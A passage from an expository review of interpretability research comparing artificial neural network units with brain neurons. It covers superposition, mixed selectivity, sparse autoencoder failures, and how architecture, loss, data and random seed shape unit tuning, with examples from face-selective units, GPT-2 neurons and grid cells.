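Superposition would explain polysemantic units, such as the InceptionV1 unit that responds to cats and cars, but units can also be polysemantic without it. In the earlier example of a rotated layer, both units respond to both features even though there are as many units as features. Shi and colleagues therefore define superposition by whether the features' directions overlap, not by how individual units are tuned.

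Some units also look polysemantic because the researcher has chosen the wrong variables. A network that has to multiply x by y can use the identity

xy = (x + y)²/4 − (x − y)²/4

with some units responding to the sum and others to the difference. An experimenter who varied x and y separately would find units that respond to two unrelated things, but each unit has one job. A count of polysemantic units is therefore poor evidence for superposition. To establish superposition, researchers would have to find the features themselves and show that they outnumber the units.

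### Mixed selectivity

Neuroscientists use the term "mixed selectivity" for neurons whose responses combine several variables. Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, treat this as another name for polysemanticity and cite *The importance of mixed selectivity in complex cognitive tasks* by Rigotti and colleagues (2013). The two ideas are better kept apart, because the argument for mixed selectivity is that certain combinations let a simple readout separate more conditions.

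Suppose an animal must respond if a picture is new (P = 1) or if the rule has been reversed (R = 1), but not if both are true. This is XOR again, so a threshold readout of one neuron for P and one for R must fail. Add a third neuron that fires only when both are true, so that its response is PR, and the sum

P + R − 2PR

is 1 when exactly one of them is true and 0 otherwise. The mixing has to be nonlinear. A neuron that responded to P + R would add nothing, because the readout could already form that sum by itself.

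The benefit of adding neurons that respond to combinations of variables grows quickly with the number of variables. Two on-off variables make four conditions, which can be sorted into "respond" and "don't respond" in 16 ways. A threshold readout of two pure neurons can produce 14 of these, and adding a third neuron for the combination of the two variables allows all 16. With three variables, three pure neurons allow 104 of the 256 possible sortings, and four more neurons, one for each combination of variables, allow all of them. With four variables, pure neurons allow 1,882 of 65,536, or less than 3 per cent.

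Relying on the PR neuron also has a drawback. A readout trained to detect new pictures from it while the rule was reversed would fail as soon as the rule changed back, whereas a readout of the pure P neuron would keep working.

The PR neuron has mixed selectivity but is not polysemantic, because it responds to a single condition. A unit whose activation is the sum of a response to cats and a response to cars is polysemantic, but it does not help compute XOR. Superposition also serves a different purpose from nonlinear mixing. It packs many features into fewer dimensions, while nonlinear mixing spreads a few variables over a larger number of dimensions. Knowing only that neurons in some area "mix" their inputs is not enough to tell which of these is happening.

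### How sparse autoencoders recover features

If features are directions, researchers need a way to find them without knowing in advance what they are. A sparse autoencoder takes the list of activations y from one layer and computes

z = TopK(Ey), ŷ = Dz

where E and D are learned weights and z is a much longer list than y. Its entries are called latents. TopK keeps the k largest and sets the rest to zero, and the loss is the squared difference between y and its reconstruction ŷ. Each column of D is a direction in the original layer, so the autoencoder has to rebuild every pattern of activity from a handful of directions chosen from a large set. If the layer really is a sum of a few active features, the cheapest solution should be to learn those features. Older versions use a penalty on the total of z instead of TopK, which also makes every latent read too low.

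An autoencoder can reconstruct activations accurately even if its latents don't match the network's true features. Bal trained autoencoders with 128 latents on the eight-unit network, where the 22 true features are known. With four latents active at a time, all 22 had a close match among the latents. With 13 active, the reconstruction error was more than 30 times smaller, but only 11 per cent of the features had a match. Thirteen latents can reproduce eight activations almost exactly whichever directions they point in, so they don't have to match the true features to keep the error low. In a real network, nobody knows how many latents should be active at a time.

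Even a latent that points in the right direction may not respond to its feature. Bal found that in a well-trained autoencoder, two of the 22 matched features had a latent that never activated when the feature was present. In a badly trained one, this was true of 17 out of 22. The two failures in the good autoencoder came from features that share a dimension with opposite signs. The usual comparison ignores the sign, so one latent counts as a match for both features, but it can activate for only one of them. Bal then applied the test to a published autoencoder for GPT-2, a small language model, and could match only seven of 83 concepts. One of those seven had a latent that never activated for its concept. Seven matches are too few to estimate a rate, and the paper is a preprint by one independent researcher, but the sign problem follows from how the match is calculated.

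Hierarchies cause a related failure called feature absorption. Suppose one latent stands for dogs and another for poodles. Describing a poodle with both takes two active latents, and the autoencoder is trained to use few. If the poodle latent's direction comes to include the "dog" part, that latent is enough on its own, and the dog latent doesn't activate for poodles although it does for every other dog. An autoencoder may also split one feature into several latents, and two autoencoders trained on the same activations can learn different sets of latents. Shi and colleagues also report a finding by Korznikov and colleagues (2026) that autoencoders whose directions had barely moved from their random starting values scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on several common evaluations. A high score on those evaluations is therefore weak evidence that the latents are the network's own features.

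### Directions compared with single units and neurons

Klindt and colleagues asked whether directions are easier to interpret than single neurons in brains or single units in networks. To avoid recruiting raters, they took the five pictures that most activated a unit or direction and used another trained image network to calculate how similar those pictures were. They checked this measure against human judgements that Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel had collected. It predicted people's choices moderately well in early layers, with an area under the curve of up to 0.71, so they focused on one early layer of a ResNet-50 with 256 units.

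They then sorted pictures into 256 clusters by the activation pattern each produced, and used the average pattern of each cluster as a direction. The pictures that most strongly activated these directions resembled one another more than the pictures that most strongly activated single units. The directions also scored better than principal components and a simple sparse autoencoder. When the team added the activations of two units, most sums were harder to interpret than the more interpretable unit of the pair, but a good fraction were easier. Units that were already easy to interpret had the least to gain.

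The same procedure gave similar results in three sets of visual recordings:

- 449 sites in the macaque inferotemporal cortex, with 1,379 pictures of faces and objects
- the 159 macaque face neurons that Higgins and colleagues had compared with a β-VAE
- brain scans of eight people, each of whom saw 9,000 to 10,000 photographs

Only the first two sets are evidence about single neurons, because each voxel in a scan combines signals from many neurons. In the scans, clusters also carried over between people and between sessions better than single voxels did.

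The comparison favours clusters in two ways. A picture that scores highly for a cluster has to resemble the cluster's average across all 256 units, so these pictures should look more uniform than those that only have to activate a single unit strongly. In the brain data, noise adds to the advantage, because a few chance spikes can push an unrelated picture into one neuron's top five but tend to average out in a pattern over many neurons. Klindt and colleagues found the gap in untrained networks too, so at least part of it does not come from learned features. Their main analysis also used as many clusters as units, so a higher score for clusters cannot show that features outnumber units.

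The results for the face neurons are the most informative because two teams analysed the same cells. Higgins and colleagues found that individual neurons matched the β-VAE better than random mixtures of them did, and Klindt and colleagues later found that clusters chosen from the data matched better still. So a single neuron is a better guide to the features than a direction picked at random, but a search can find better directions.

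### How mixing lowers similarity scores

If two systems have the same features but distribute them differently across units, one-to-one matching will underestimate how much they share. Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025) calculate the size of this effect in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*. If each unit in one system carries a single feature and each unit in the other mixes n independent features equally, the best possible correlation between a pair is 1/√n, which is 0.58 for three features. If both systems mix features in pairs but pair them differently, so that one unit carries features 1 and 2 and its best partner carries 2 and 3, the correlation is 0.5.

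One experiment compared pairs of small networks that differed only in their random starting weights, each with 64 features and 8, 16 or 32 units. Almost every unit mixed the shared features so differently from its closest counterpart in the other network that their weights correlated below 0.5. Matching the latents of sparse autoencoders instead of the units raised the scores considerably for networks with 16 or 32 units, but lowered them for networks with eight, possibly because the two networks had kept different features. In full-sized image classifiers, the latents matched better than the units in deep layers, but worse in a middle layer of ResNet-50.

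The formula applies to any mixing, including that in the rotated layer, so a low one-to-one score doesn't show that superposition is the cause. The two can be distinguished with a linear mapping, which can undo a rotation but not superposition.

A linear mapping between units can give a lower score to two systems that represent all the same features than to two that share only three quarters of them. For example, two systems might each use two units to represent the same four independent, rarely active features. The first system's units have activations f₁ − f₂ and f₃ − f₄, and the second's have f₁ − f₃ and f₂ − f₄. In either system, a ReLU readout recovers each feature whenever the other feature in its unit is inactive. The unit f₁ − f₃ correlates at 0.5 with the first system's first unit and at −0.5 with its second. Because those two units are uncorrelated with each other, together they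 explain 0.25 + 0.25, or half, of the variance of f₁ − f₃. Two other systems might each devote one unit to each of four features, but have only three of those features in common. A linear mapping between them predicts three units perfectly and the fourth not at all, for an average of 75 per cent.

Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*, show that this reversal can happen with linear mapping and with two common measures that compare how similarly two systems group the same stimuli. If each system's m units are random mixtures of the same n features, those two measures give a score of roughly

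m/(m + n)

With 100 units and 1,000 features, the score is about 0.09, even though the two systems represent the same features. The features may still be recoverable. Recovering them takes on the order of k·ln(n/k) units, where n is the total number of features and k is the number active at once. With ten of 1,000 features active, k·ln(n/k) is about 46.

The calculation relies on the two systems mixing their features in unrelated ways. Evidence for privileged axes suggests that real systems may not do this, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that some tuning, from edges to faces, recurs across individuals and species. The only trained networks they tested were artificial vision encoders, versions of DINO and CLIP. For most pairs, one network's latents predicted the other network's activations better than the first network's raw activations did. However, they trained the two autoencoders jointly,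 with a loss that also rewarded translating one network's activity into the other's, so the latents were partly optimised for this prediction.

Longon and colleagues avoided this problem when they compared networks with people, because they trained the autoencoders on the network alone. When they replaced units with latents, linear predictions of scans of one person's higher visual areas improved by 13.9 per cent for ResNet-50 and 3.5 per cent for an image transformer. Results for three other people were similar. The gain suggests that a linear mapping from raw units misses something the brain also represents. But the team concedes that an autoencoder may build new combinations instead of recovering old ones. Voxels also cannot show how a single neuron mixes its features, and Longon and colleagues are unsure whether brains use superposition at all.

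### Large signals and small ones

Most of these methods favour whatever makes activations vary most, which can be misleading. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a network that learned to report two independent properties of its input, an easy one that a weighted sum could compute and a hard one that required a nonlinear computation. It got both right on new inputs. In the layer just before the output, the easy property explained over 50 per cent of the variance and the hard one about 5 per cent, although the output used both in the same way. Most units responded to the easy property, and even those that carried the hard one tended to vary more with the easy one.

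Suppose one unit's activation is 3e + h, where e is the easy property and h the hard one, with equal variance. The easy property explains 90 per cent of the unit's variance, so an experimenter would reasonably label the unit "e". If a second unit carries e alone, the next layer can subtract three times its activation from the first and recover h exactly. In a neuron, h could also be lost in the trial-to-trial noise. The label "e" would be accurate, but it would omit h, the property for which the rest of the system depends on this unit.

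Part of the bias comes from the order of learning, since networks usually learn easy properties first. Training networks on the hard property first narrowed the gap. Networks can also compute a nonlinear property in several ways that no linear mapping converts into one another, so networks that solve the same hard problem may resemble one another less than expected. In one comparison, networks trained on several hard tasks looked more like networks trained on easy tasks than like one another. High similarity between a network and a brain might therefore mean only that both represent the easy properties. It is not known whether brains have the same bias. Lampinen and colleagues raise the question but do not test it.

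Principal component analysis favours directions with high variance. It finds the direction along which activations vary most, then the direction at right angles to it that accounts for most of the remaining variance, and so on. The number of components needed varies widely between networks. *NISP* (2017), a paper on removing unnecessary units, reports that 2,234 components account for 95 per cent of the variance in AlexNet's last hidden layer, which has 4,096 units. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that a single component accounts for over 90 per cent of the variance in layers 3 to 7 of Pythia-160M, a small language model. The top component accounts for less than 5 per cent in untrained copies, and for only 6 per cent in the trained model after the final step that rescales each token's vector. A direction can therefore dominate a layer's variance without dominating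 the input to the output layer. It can also distort a sparse autoencoder, because training to reduce squared error favours reconstructing the largest signals accurately.

It always takes fewer principal components than single units to account for a given share of the variance, because the method selects components for that purpose, so the comparison doesn't show which are easier to understand. Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying and interpreting tuning dimensions in deep networks*, tested interpretability on an artificial set of edge filters that differed in three known properties: angle, spacing and which side was dark. Principal components missed the angle. Independent component analysis, which looks for statistically independent directions and does not require them to be perpendicular, found all three. In the first two layers of InceptionV1, it also found every edge property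 and colour contrast that the team expected from Olah and colleagues' description of the units. The team identified these by eye, knowing what to look for, which makes false matches more likely. Still, the result suggests that describing a family of units by the few properties in which they differ is a useful compromise between describing single units and describing the whole layer.

### The defence of the single neuron

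Whittington and Dorrell's two constraints, that firing rates cannot be negative and that spikes use energy, could explain why single neurons are interpretable. Suppose two neurons must represent two independent variables, a and b, each ranging from −1 to 1. If each neuron represents one variable, it needs a baseline of 1 to keep its rate from going negative, so the two average rates add up to 2. If the neurons instead represent (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2, each combination can fall to −1.41, so each neuron needs a baseline of 1.41 and the total rises to 2.83. The mixed arrangement carries the same information but uses 41 per cent more spikes.

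The result depends on whether a and b can be extreme at the same time. Here they can, so mixed neurons need a higher total baseline than pure ones. If |a| + |b| never exceeds 1, the mixtures stay between −0.71 and 0.71, and a total baseline of 1.41 is enough, while the pure neurons still need 2. The theory therefore makes the testable prediction that neurons should separate variables that reach their extremes together and mix variables that don't. Whittington and Dorrell cite work that uses this principle to explain why the firing patterns of grid cells warp towards rewards.

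Single-neuron tuning might also reveal which procedure a system uses. In a variant of XOR devised by Jarvis and colleagues, a third input separates the two answers by a distance Δ. A network can use this input directly, or it can ignore it and compute XOR from the other two. The hidden layer represents the four possible inputs with two units when Δ is large and with four units, one for each input, when Δ is small, so one can tell from the units which solution the network has learned. Whittington and Dorrell calculate that the energy use of the two solutions changes with Δ in a way that would produce the same switch. The units in the four-unit solution have mixed selectivity, because they respond to combinations of inputs, but they are still easy to interpret.

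They use place cells and grid cells as their biological example. When reduced to a few principal components, the activity of the two populations looks much alike as a rat explores a room, but the maps of single neurons are plainly different. They admit that the example is slightly unfair, since other population analyses would separate the two. They claim only that tuning provides extra evidence about the procedure, which researchers have no reason to ignore.

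The energy argument and the case for superposition apply under different conditions. The energy argument assumes that there are as many neurons as variables, and its best examples come from navigation and from tasks with a few well-defined variables. Superposition requires more features than units, with most features absent at any moment, which describes natural images and text better. A single unit could therefore be worth comparing with a neuron in the entorhinal cortex, even if it is not worth comparing with one in the inferotemporal cortex.

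The population view is right that a single unit or neuron is rarely the best description of a feature. The stronger claim that individual axes are arbitrary conflicts with the rotation tests. If that claim were true, a neuron as selective as the Jennifer Aniston neuron would also be very unlikely.

A high one-to-one score between a network and a brain is therefore strong evidence that they share features, but a low score is ambiguous, as is a low score under linear mapping if either system uses superposition. Researchers can reduce the ambiguity by repeating the comparison with recovered features, provided that they fit the autoencoder without using the other system and include a control with random directions. The most direct test in the brain would be to use one set of pictures to find a direction across many neurons, then shift the neurons' activity along it while the animal judges new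 pictures. Experimenters could compare the effect on the animal's choices with the effects of driving the single best neuron and of an equally strong shift in a random direction.

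## How do architecture, loss, data and task change what units represent?

Engineers choose how a network's units connect, which loss training reduces, which examples the network receives and what task it performs. These choices influence what each hidden unit responds to, but engineers do not set that directly. To find out why a unit responds as it does, researchers can change one of these choices, retrain the network and see how its units' responses differ.

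### Changing one thing at a time

Richards, Lillicrap and colleagues (2019), in *A deep learning framework for neuroscience*, describe an artificial network by three things its designers specify: the architecture, the objective function (usually a loss) and the learning rule that adjusts the weights. They argue that neuroscience would advance faster if neuroscientists paid more attention to the same three things in the brain. *Beyond the reducing valve* adds the training data as a fourth. The loss and the data together define the task, so neither list includes it separately. For example, a network that learns to name people and one that learns to name objects can use the same loss formula but have different tasks because their training data differ.

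Researchers can read a network's loss in its code but can only conjecture about a brain's. *Toward an Integration of Deep Learning and Neuroscience* (Marblestone, Wayne and Kording, 2016) proposes that the brain optimises losses, and that these differ between brain areas and change during development. If this is right, no single loss will explain the tuning of all neurons.

In a controlled comparison, researchers train two groups of networks that differ in one factor and repeat each training run with several random seeds. A seed sets the random starting weights and usually the order of the examples. If networks from different groups differ more than networks within the same group, the factor probably caused the difference. Changing only one factor is hard, because removing a category from the training data also reduces the number of pictures, and a deeper network usually has more units.

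Nobody can run this experiment on a brain, because an animal develops only once and researchers cannot adjust its loss. Data is the easiest factor to change, and even that takes great effort. *A Whole-Brain Topographic Ontology* describes macaques raised for a year without seeing a face. Their carers wore masks, and dividers hid the other monkeys. Brain scans then found none of the usual face regions, although regions for hands, bodies and scenes had developed in their normal places. Seeing faces later never made the face regions as strong as in other monkeys. The animals also missed a year of ordinary social life, a confound that does not arise when faces are removed from a network's training data.

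### Selective units before any training

The simplest way to isolate the effect of architecture is to study an untrained network. In *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks*, Baek, Song and colleagues (2021) gave 100 copies of AlexNet random weights and showed them greyscale pictures of faces, scrambled faces and four kinds of object. The last convolutional layer has 43,264 units, counting each position of a channel separately. On average, 250 of them responded more to faces than to the other pictures, at a significance level of 0.001. Chance alone would produce about 22 such units. The units also responded selectively to faces that the team had not used to find them, and responded less when the parts of a face were scrambled.

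Random weights can produce such preferences because a layer contains many different weighted sums. Faces differ from chairs in their average pattern of light and dark, and a random sum will usually respond a little more to one or the other. If these differences follow a bell curve, about 0.6 per cent of the sums will favour faces by more than 2.5 standard deviations, or some 270 units in a layer of this size. This estimate leaves out the four earlier layers that the inputs have already passed through. Face-selective units made up 0.008 per cent of the first layer and 0.58 per cent of the fifth, so the stacked nonlinear steps contribute a good deal.

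In the set of units that Baek and colleagues examined most closely in the untrained network, more were selective for horns (772) than for faces (465), while 107 were selective for flowers, 63 for chairs and 7 for hands. When they tested 1,000 classes of photograph, they found selective units for 39. Classes whose pictures produced similar patterns of activity tended to have more selective units, with a correlation of 0.59. The untrained network is therefore no evidence that a special mechanism for faces must have evolved, though it doesn't rule one out in animals.

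Nasr and colleagues showed 336 pictures of 1 to 30 dots to a network trained to recognise objects, and found that 9.6 per cent of the 37,632 units in its last convolutional layer were selective for the number of dots. They used seven pictures for each combination of number and picture type. *On Numerosity of Deep Neural Networks* (Zhang and Wu, 2020) repeated the analysis with more pictures. The proportion fell to about 2 per cent with 20 pictures per combination, and to zero with 80. With seven, the proportion was higher in an untrained network, at 12.8 per cent, than in the trained one. Zhang and Wu concluded that the units had seemed selective only because the sample was too small.

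That is only part of the explanation. To count as number-selective, a unit had to show a significant effect of number (p below 0.01) and no significant effect of the type of picture, such as dots of equal total area. If the test's assumptions held, at most 1 per cent of units would meet the first condition by chance, not 9.6 per cent. But the second condition gets harder to meet as the sample grows, because more pictures make smaller effects of dot size or spacing detectable. Many of the units that stopped qualifying probably did carry information about number, mixed with information about appearance. The stricter test is still useful, since about 60 per cent of units passed it with 100 pictures per combination when Zhang and Wu trained the same architecture to count. But even that network's accuracy fell from 95.6 to 64.2 per cent when the dots varied 50 per cent more in size than in training.

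*Emergence of Emotion Selectivity in Deep Neural Networks* explains a unit's number tuning as the sum of some inputs that grow with number and others that shrink. Suppose one input gives 0, 0.8 and 1 for 1, 5 and 30 dots, and another gives 1, 0.8 and 0. Their sum is 1, 1.6 and 1, so a unit that adds them responds most to five dots. Training changes this tuning. According to *Spontaneous representation of numerosity zero in a deep neural network*, number units in an untrained network mostly preferred numbers at the extremes of the range and varied more in their responses, whereas those in a trained network, like real neurons, also preferred numbers in the middle.

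A count of selective units therefore means little without the same count from an untrained copy. Counts also vary between seeds. The standard deviation across Baek and colleagues' 100 networks was 63 units, so two networks of the same kind would typically differ by about 89 (63 × √2). Comparing the averages of two groups of ten networks reduces the uncertainty in the difference to about 28.

### Training without faces

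Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *The Face Module Emerged in a Deep Convolutional Neural Network*, ran a version of the mask experiment on AlexNet. Software and two human raters removed every picture containing a human or primate face, including cartoon faces, from ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs. The team trained AlexNet on the remaining 662,619 pictures in 736 categories and compared it with an ordinary AlexNet, looking at whole channels rather than single positions. To test recognition, they froze the convolutional layers of both networks and trained new output layers on faces and objects.

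| Measure | Trained with faces | Trained without faces |
|---|---|---|
| Face-selective channels in the fifth layer | 4 | 2 |
| Response to faces divided by response to the next best category | 3.63 | 1.29 |
| Faces correctly classified as faces | 93.9% | 86.5% |
| Individual people correctly identified | 65.9% | 69.3% |

The network trained without faces still had channels that responded most strongly to faces, but only 29 per cent more than to the next-highest category. It also lacked the stronger response to upright than to inverted faces that is typical of face processing in people and monkeys. Yet its features distinguished individuals slightly better than those of the ordinary network. Xu and colleagues suggest that its responses to different faces were less alike, which makes individuals easier to tell apart but faces harder to distinguish as a category.

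They conclude that a face module can arise from experience of other objects. Their comparison doesn't quite establish this, because it includes no untrained network, and Baek and colleagues found face-selective units in untrained networks. The ordinary AlexNet had also trained on nearly twice as many pictures and 264 more categories than the face-deprived one. A fairer control would have removed the same number of pictures at random. A ResNet-18 trained without faces gave similar recognition results, so at least the general abilities are not specific to AlexNet.

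Baek and colleagues also trained their networks on three image sets: a version of ImageNet with hardly any faces, the original ImageNet, and the original with faces added. Their selectivity index fell after training on the first set, as expected, and rose after training on the third, although the added faces came from the study's own pictures, so the networks had been trained on the test material. More surprisingly, the index also fell after training on the original ImageNet, where faces appear in many photographs but never as a labelled category, and it fell at least as much as it did without faces. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, however, training on the original ImageNet produced much stronger face channels than training on a version without faces. Averaging over a whole channel, or using ordinary photographs instead of carefully matched ones, may explain the disagreement, but nobody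 has run both measures on the same networks.

All the trained groups had fewer face-selective units than the untrained group. The index comparison included 4,267 units from untrained networks, 2,452 from networks trained without faces and 3,585 from networks trained with added faces. Yet the networks trained with added faces detected faces best. Training seems to have removed many weak preferences and sharpened some of the rest.

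### With labels and without

An animal receives very few labels, so it matters whether the units of an image classifier depend on having them. Supervised training compares the network's answer with a label. In contrastive training, a common kind of self-supervised training, the network instead receives two altered versions of one photograph, cropped or recoloured, and has to give them similar outputs while keeping other photographs apart. For one version, the loss is

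−ln( e^(s₊/T) / (e^(s₊/T) + Σ e^(s_j/T)) )

where s₊ is the similarity between the outputs for the two versions, each s_j is the similarity to another photograph, and T is a constant. Take T = 0.1, s₊ = 0.9 and a single other photograph, of a different poodle, with a similarity of 0.8. The loss is 0.31. If the network pushes the second poodle away until the similarity is 0.5, the loss falls to 0.02. A supervised classifier gains nothing from telling the two poodles apart, because both have the label "poodle". The two losses thus ask for nearly opposite things where pictures of the same category are concerned.

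Training with and without labels can produce similar units and a similar match to the brain. Zhuang and colleagues reported in *Unsupervised neural network models of the ventral visual stream* (2021) that contrastive networks, which train without labels, predicted the responses of neurons in the monkey visual system at least as well as supervised networks did. Older losses without labels, such as restoring the colours of a grey picture, did worse with the same architecture. In *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category selectivity* (2024), Prince, Alvarez and Konkle found that a network trained without labels developed separate sets of units for faces, bodies, scenes and written words. Silencing one set mainly harmed recognition of the matching category. Category-selective units can therefore form without labels, probably because pictures of one category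 resemble one another in so many ways that even a loss that separates individual photographs leaves them close together.

A more radical change of loss is to train the network to predict recorded brain activity instead of to perform a task. *Higher visual areas act like domain-general filters* did this separately for several human visual areas, then tested how well each network's features could distinguish individual faces. Features from the network fitted to the fusiform face area, a region that responds strongly to faces, did better than those fitted to other areas and better than those of a network trained on a task. The loss did not reward telling people apart, so that ability must have come from the face area's responses and whatever the architecture contributed.

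### Faces, objects or both

Dobs, Martinez and colleagues (2022) varied the training task in *Brain-like functional specialization emerges spontaneously in deep neural networks*. They trained one VGG-16 to recognise 1,714 people, another to recognise 423 kinds of object and a third to do both. Features learned for recognising objects worked poorly for identifying faces, and vice versa. The third network used the same layers for both tasks, and its design reserved no channels for either.

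The team silenced channels in this third network and measured the damage to each task. In the later layers, the channels that mattered most for faces were largely different from those that mattered most for objects, so removing one group harmed one task much more than the other. Early layers showed little of this division. Other pairs of categories also relied on separate channels, to varying degrees. This test is better evidence of specialisation than a count of units that respond to faces, because it measures the effect of removing channels, and even an untrained network can contain units that respond to faces.

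Dobs and colleagues conjecture that brains also have specialised regions because the two tasks need different features. The network supports the idea that the demands of the tasks can be sufficient to cause a division. It cannot show that they caused the division in the brain, where growth, the resources that long connections require and the timing of early experience could all favour separate regions. The network's face channels also do not sit side by side as face neurons do, because the channels of a convolutional layer have no positions relative to one another.

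The training task also affects how networks handle cases they were not trained on. In *Human-like face pareidolia emerges in deep neural networks*, Gupta and Dobs (2025) compared VGG-16 networks trained on different combinations of identifying faces, detecting faces, categorising objects and detecting objects. Pareidolia is seeing a face where there is none, such as in a power socket. As measured by magnetic fields outside the head, people's brains represented such pictures more like networks whose training included categorising objects than like networks trained only on faces.

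### Comparing many networks at once

Experiments on one factor use one or two architectures, so their results might not hold for others. Storrs, Kietzmann and colleagues (2021), in *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human IT Well*, tested nine architectures, ranging in depth from AlexNet, with 8 layers, to DenseNet, with 201. They compared each network with scans of the inferotemporal cortex of 24 people looking at 62 pictures. For each of the 1,891 possible pairs of pictures, they calculated how different the brain's two responses were and how different the network's were, and then correlated the two sets of differences.

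They scored every network with random weights and after training on ImageNet. They also scored it before and after a fitting step, which reduced every layer to its 100 largest principal components and gave each component a weight chosen to match the brain. The fitted versions had to predict pictures and people left out of the fitting. The averages, as shares of the variance that noise left explainable, were:

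| Network | Before fitting | After fitting |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 12% | 21% |
| Trained | 19% | 48% |

(The paper also gives the figure for trained networks before fitting as 21 per cent.) Training and fitting each helped only modestly alone, but together they quadrupled the score. Storrs and colleagues infer that training gives a network many of the right features in the wrong proportions. For example, two networks might both detect edges at every angle, but one might have equal numbers of units for each angle while the other has nearly all its units devoted to vertical edges. The same pictures could then be similar in one network and different in the other, and reweighting the features would remove this mismatch. Training on ImageNet apparently produces features that matter to the inferotemporal cortex, but not in the proportions found there.

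After fitting, the nine architectures did about equally well. Neither depth nor accuracy on ImageNet predicted the score, with correlations of 0.20 and 0.32. But with only nine networks, a correlation must exceed about 0.67 to be significant by the usual standard, so the study could have missed a moderate effect of depth. A separate, more informative test showed that the fitted networks differed from one another no more than the people in the study did. Storrs and colleagues write that all nine explain most of the explainable variance, but the average was 48 per cent, slightly less than half.

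Architecture has a clearer effect on where in the network the match occurs. In the untrained networks, all layers matched the inferotemporal cortex about equally well, while in the trained ones the match peaked between half and three quarters of the way through the network. *Comparison of deep neural networks to spatio-temporal cortical dynamics* had also found in 2016 that architecture alone produced some similarity to the brain, but that the network's stages matched the brain's in order only after training.

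In *A large-scale examination of inductive biases* (2024), Conwell, Prince and colleagues compared far more networks, 224 in all, using sets that differed mainly in one respect. Convolutional networks and transformers predicted human visual cortex almost equally well, and so did networks trained with different losses. The training pictures made the largest and most consistent difference. Conwell and colleagues noted that networks with similar scores still represented pictures in clearly different ways, and suspected that the standard mapping from network to brain is too flexible to tell them apart. Similar scores for different designs are therefore at least as good a reason to doubt the measure as to conclude that architecture and loss are separate dimensions of design. *Beyond the reducing valve* takes a finding of this kind as confirmation of the second view. None of these scores describes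 individual units, because principal components and weighted sums both hide the axes on which single units lie.

Two studies from 2025 varied scale under controlled conditions and came to different conclusions. Gokce and Schrimpf trained more than 600 networks for *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*. As models and data sets grew, the networks' behaviour kept becoming more like that of people, but their match to neural recordings levelled off. Raugel and colleagues trained a family of self-supervised transformers for *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models*, and the best match to human brain activity came from the largest models, trained longest on pictures of the kind people see. The two studies used different brain data, losses and pictures, so they don't strictly contradict each other. Both results allow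 that the choice of pictures matters, which agrees with Conwell and colleagues. Increasing size alone does not seem to reliably make a network more like a brain.

### Which units return with another seed?

Storrs and colleagues used one trained copy of each architecture and acknowledge that they could not separate the effect of architecture from that of the random seed, which sets the starting weights. When Mehrer and colleagues changed only the starting weights of an image network in *Individual differences among deep neural network models* (2020), accuracy stayed about the same, but the later layers represented the pictures in substantially different ways.

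Some kinds of unit appear reliably across networks. Olah and colleagues found edge and colour-contrast units in the first layer of every vision model they examined. When Xu and colleagues trained five more networks on data without faces, each developed one or two face-selective channels, always weaker than those in the ordinary AlexNet. Showing that the same individual unit recurs, rather than the same kind of unit, is a stricter test because it requires one-to-one matching between networks.

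In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024), Gurnee and colleagues applied the stricter test to language models. They recorded the feed-forward units in five copies of GPT-2, trained from different seeds, over 100 million tokens of text, and looked for each unit's most highly correlated partner in the other copies. To allow for the size of the search, they compared these correlations with those for randomly rotated layers. Only 1 to 5 per cent of the units had a consistent counterpart, though 1 per cent of the 98,304 feed-forward units in a medium-sized GPT-2 is still nearly a thousand.

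The recurring units were also unusually easy to describe. Some responded to particular letters or to the position of a token in the text, and others made the model more or less certain of its next word. The other 95 per cent or more did not recur, so a description of what one of them responds to applies mostly to a single training run. The networks may still share features that they distribute differently over their units, as superposition would allow. Anyone who finds a striking unit in one language model should therefore look for it in a separately trained copy before drawing conclusions about language models, let alone brains.

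### Grid cells in networks that navigate

When a network develops a kind of unit found in the brain without being designed to, one natural inference is that the brain has such neurons for the same reason. The longest argument about this inference concerns grid cells, neurons that fire when an animal is at the points of a triangular lattice across the floor.

Rodents can return home in a roughly straight line without external cues by tracking their own speed and direction, an ability called path integration. Soon after grid cells were discovered, path integration became the leading proposal for their function. *Accurate path integration in continuous attractor network models of grid cells* (2008) showed that a hand-designed network could integrate velocity accurately and produce grid-like responses, which meant that grid cells could serve this purpose. It did not show whether a system that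 learned the task would develop them.

In 2018, two groups reported that networks trained to track position developed grid-like activity. Banino and colleagues, in *Vector-based navigation using grid-like representations in artificial agents*, gave a recurrent network the speed and turning of a simulated rat and trained it to output the activity of simulated place cells and head-direction cells. In one layer, 129 of the 512 units developed grid-like maps. Cueva and Wei, in *Emergence of grid-like representations by training recurrent neural networks*, trained networks to output the rat's coordinates and also found regular lattices, though in a square enclosure these were closer to square than triangular.

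To decide whether a map is grid-like, researchers compare it with shifted copies of itself, rotate the resulting pattern by various angles and correlate each rotated version with the original. A common grid score is

min(r₆₀, r₁₂₀) − max(r₃₀, r₉₀, r₁₅₀)

where r₆₀ is the correlation after a rotation of 60 degrees, and so on. A triangular lattice looks the same after every 60 degrees, so its score is high. A square lattice looks the same after 90 degrees and gets a negative score.

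An early problem was that grid-like units depended on the details of training. In Banino and colleagues' network they appeared only with dropout, which switches off random units during training. Li, Deng and Wang (2020), in *Grid Cells Are Ubiquitous in Neural Networks*, reproduced them in networks that navigated partly or wholly by vision, given suitable training parameters. They also found grid-like behaviour in feedforward networks trained on non-spatial tasks. Li and colleagues took this as support for the grid code as an effective representation in general. But it is a problem for the claim about path integration, because if networks with other tasks have grid-like units, finding such units is weak evidence of what a network is for.

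Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete made the full case against the inference in *No free lunch from deep learning in neuroscience* (2022). They trained large numbers of networks with different architectures, training settings and forms of output. Nearly all the networks learned to path-integrate, but few developed grid-like units. Whether these units appeared depended mainly on how the researchers chose to represent position in the output. Triangular lattices emerged when the output used place cells whose bump of activity had a ring of inhibition around it, but not when it used coordinates or place cells with a simple bump.

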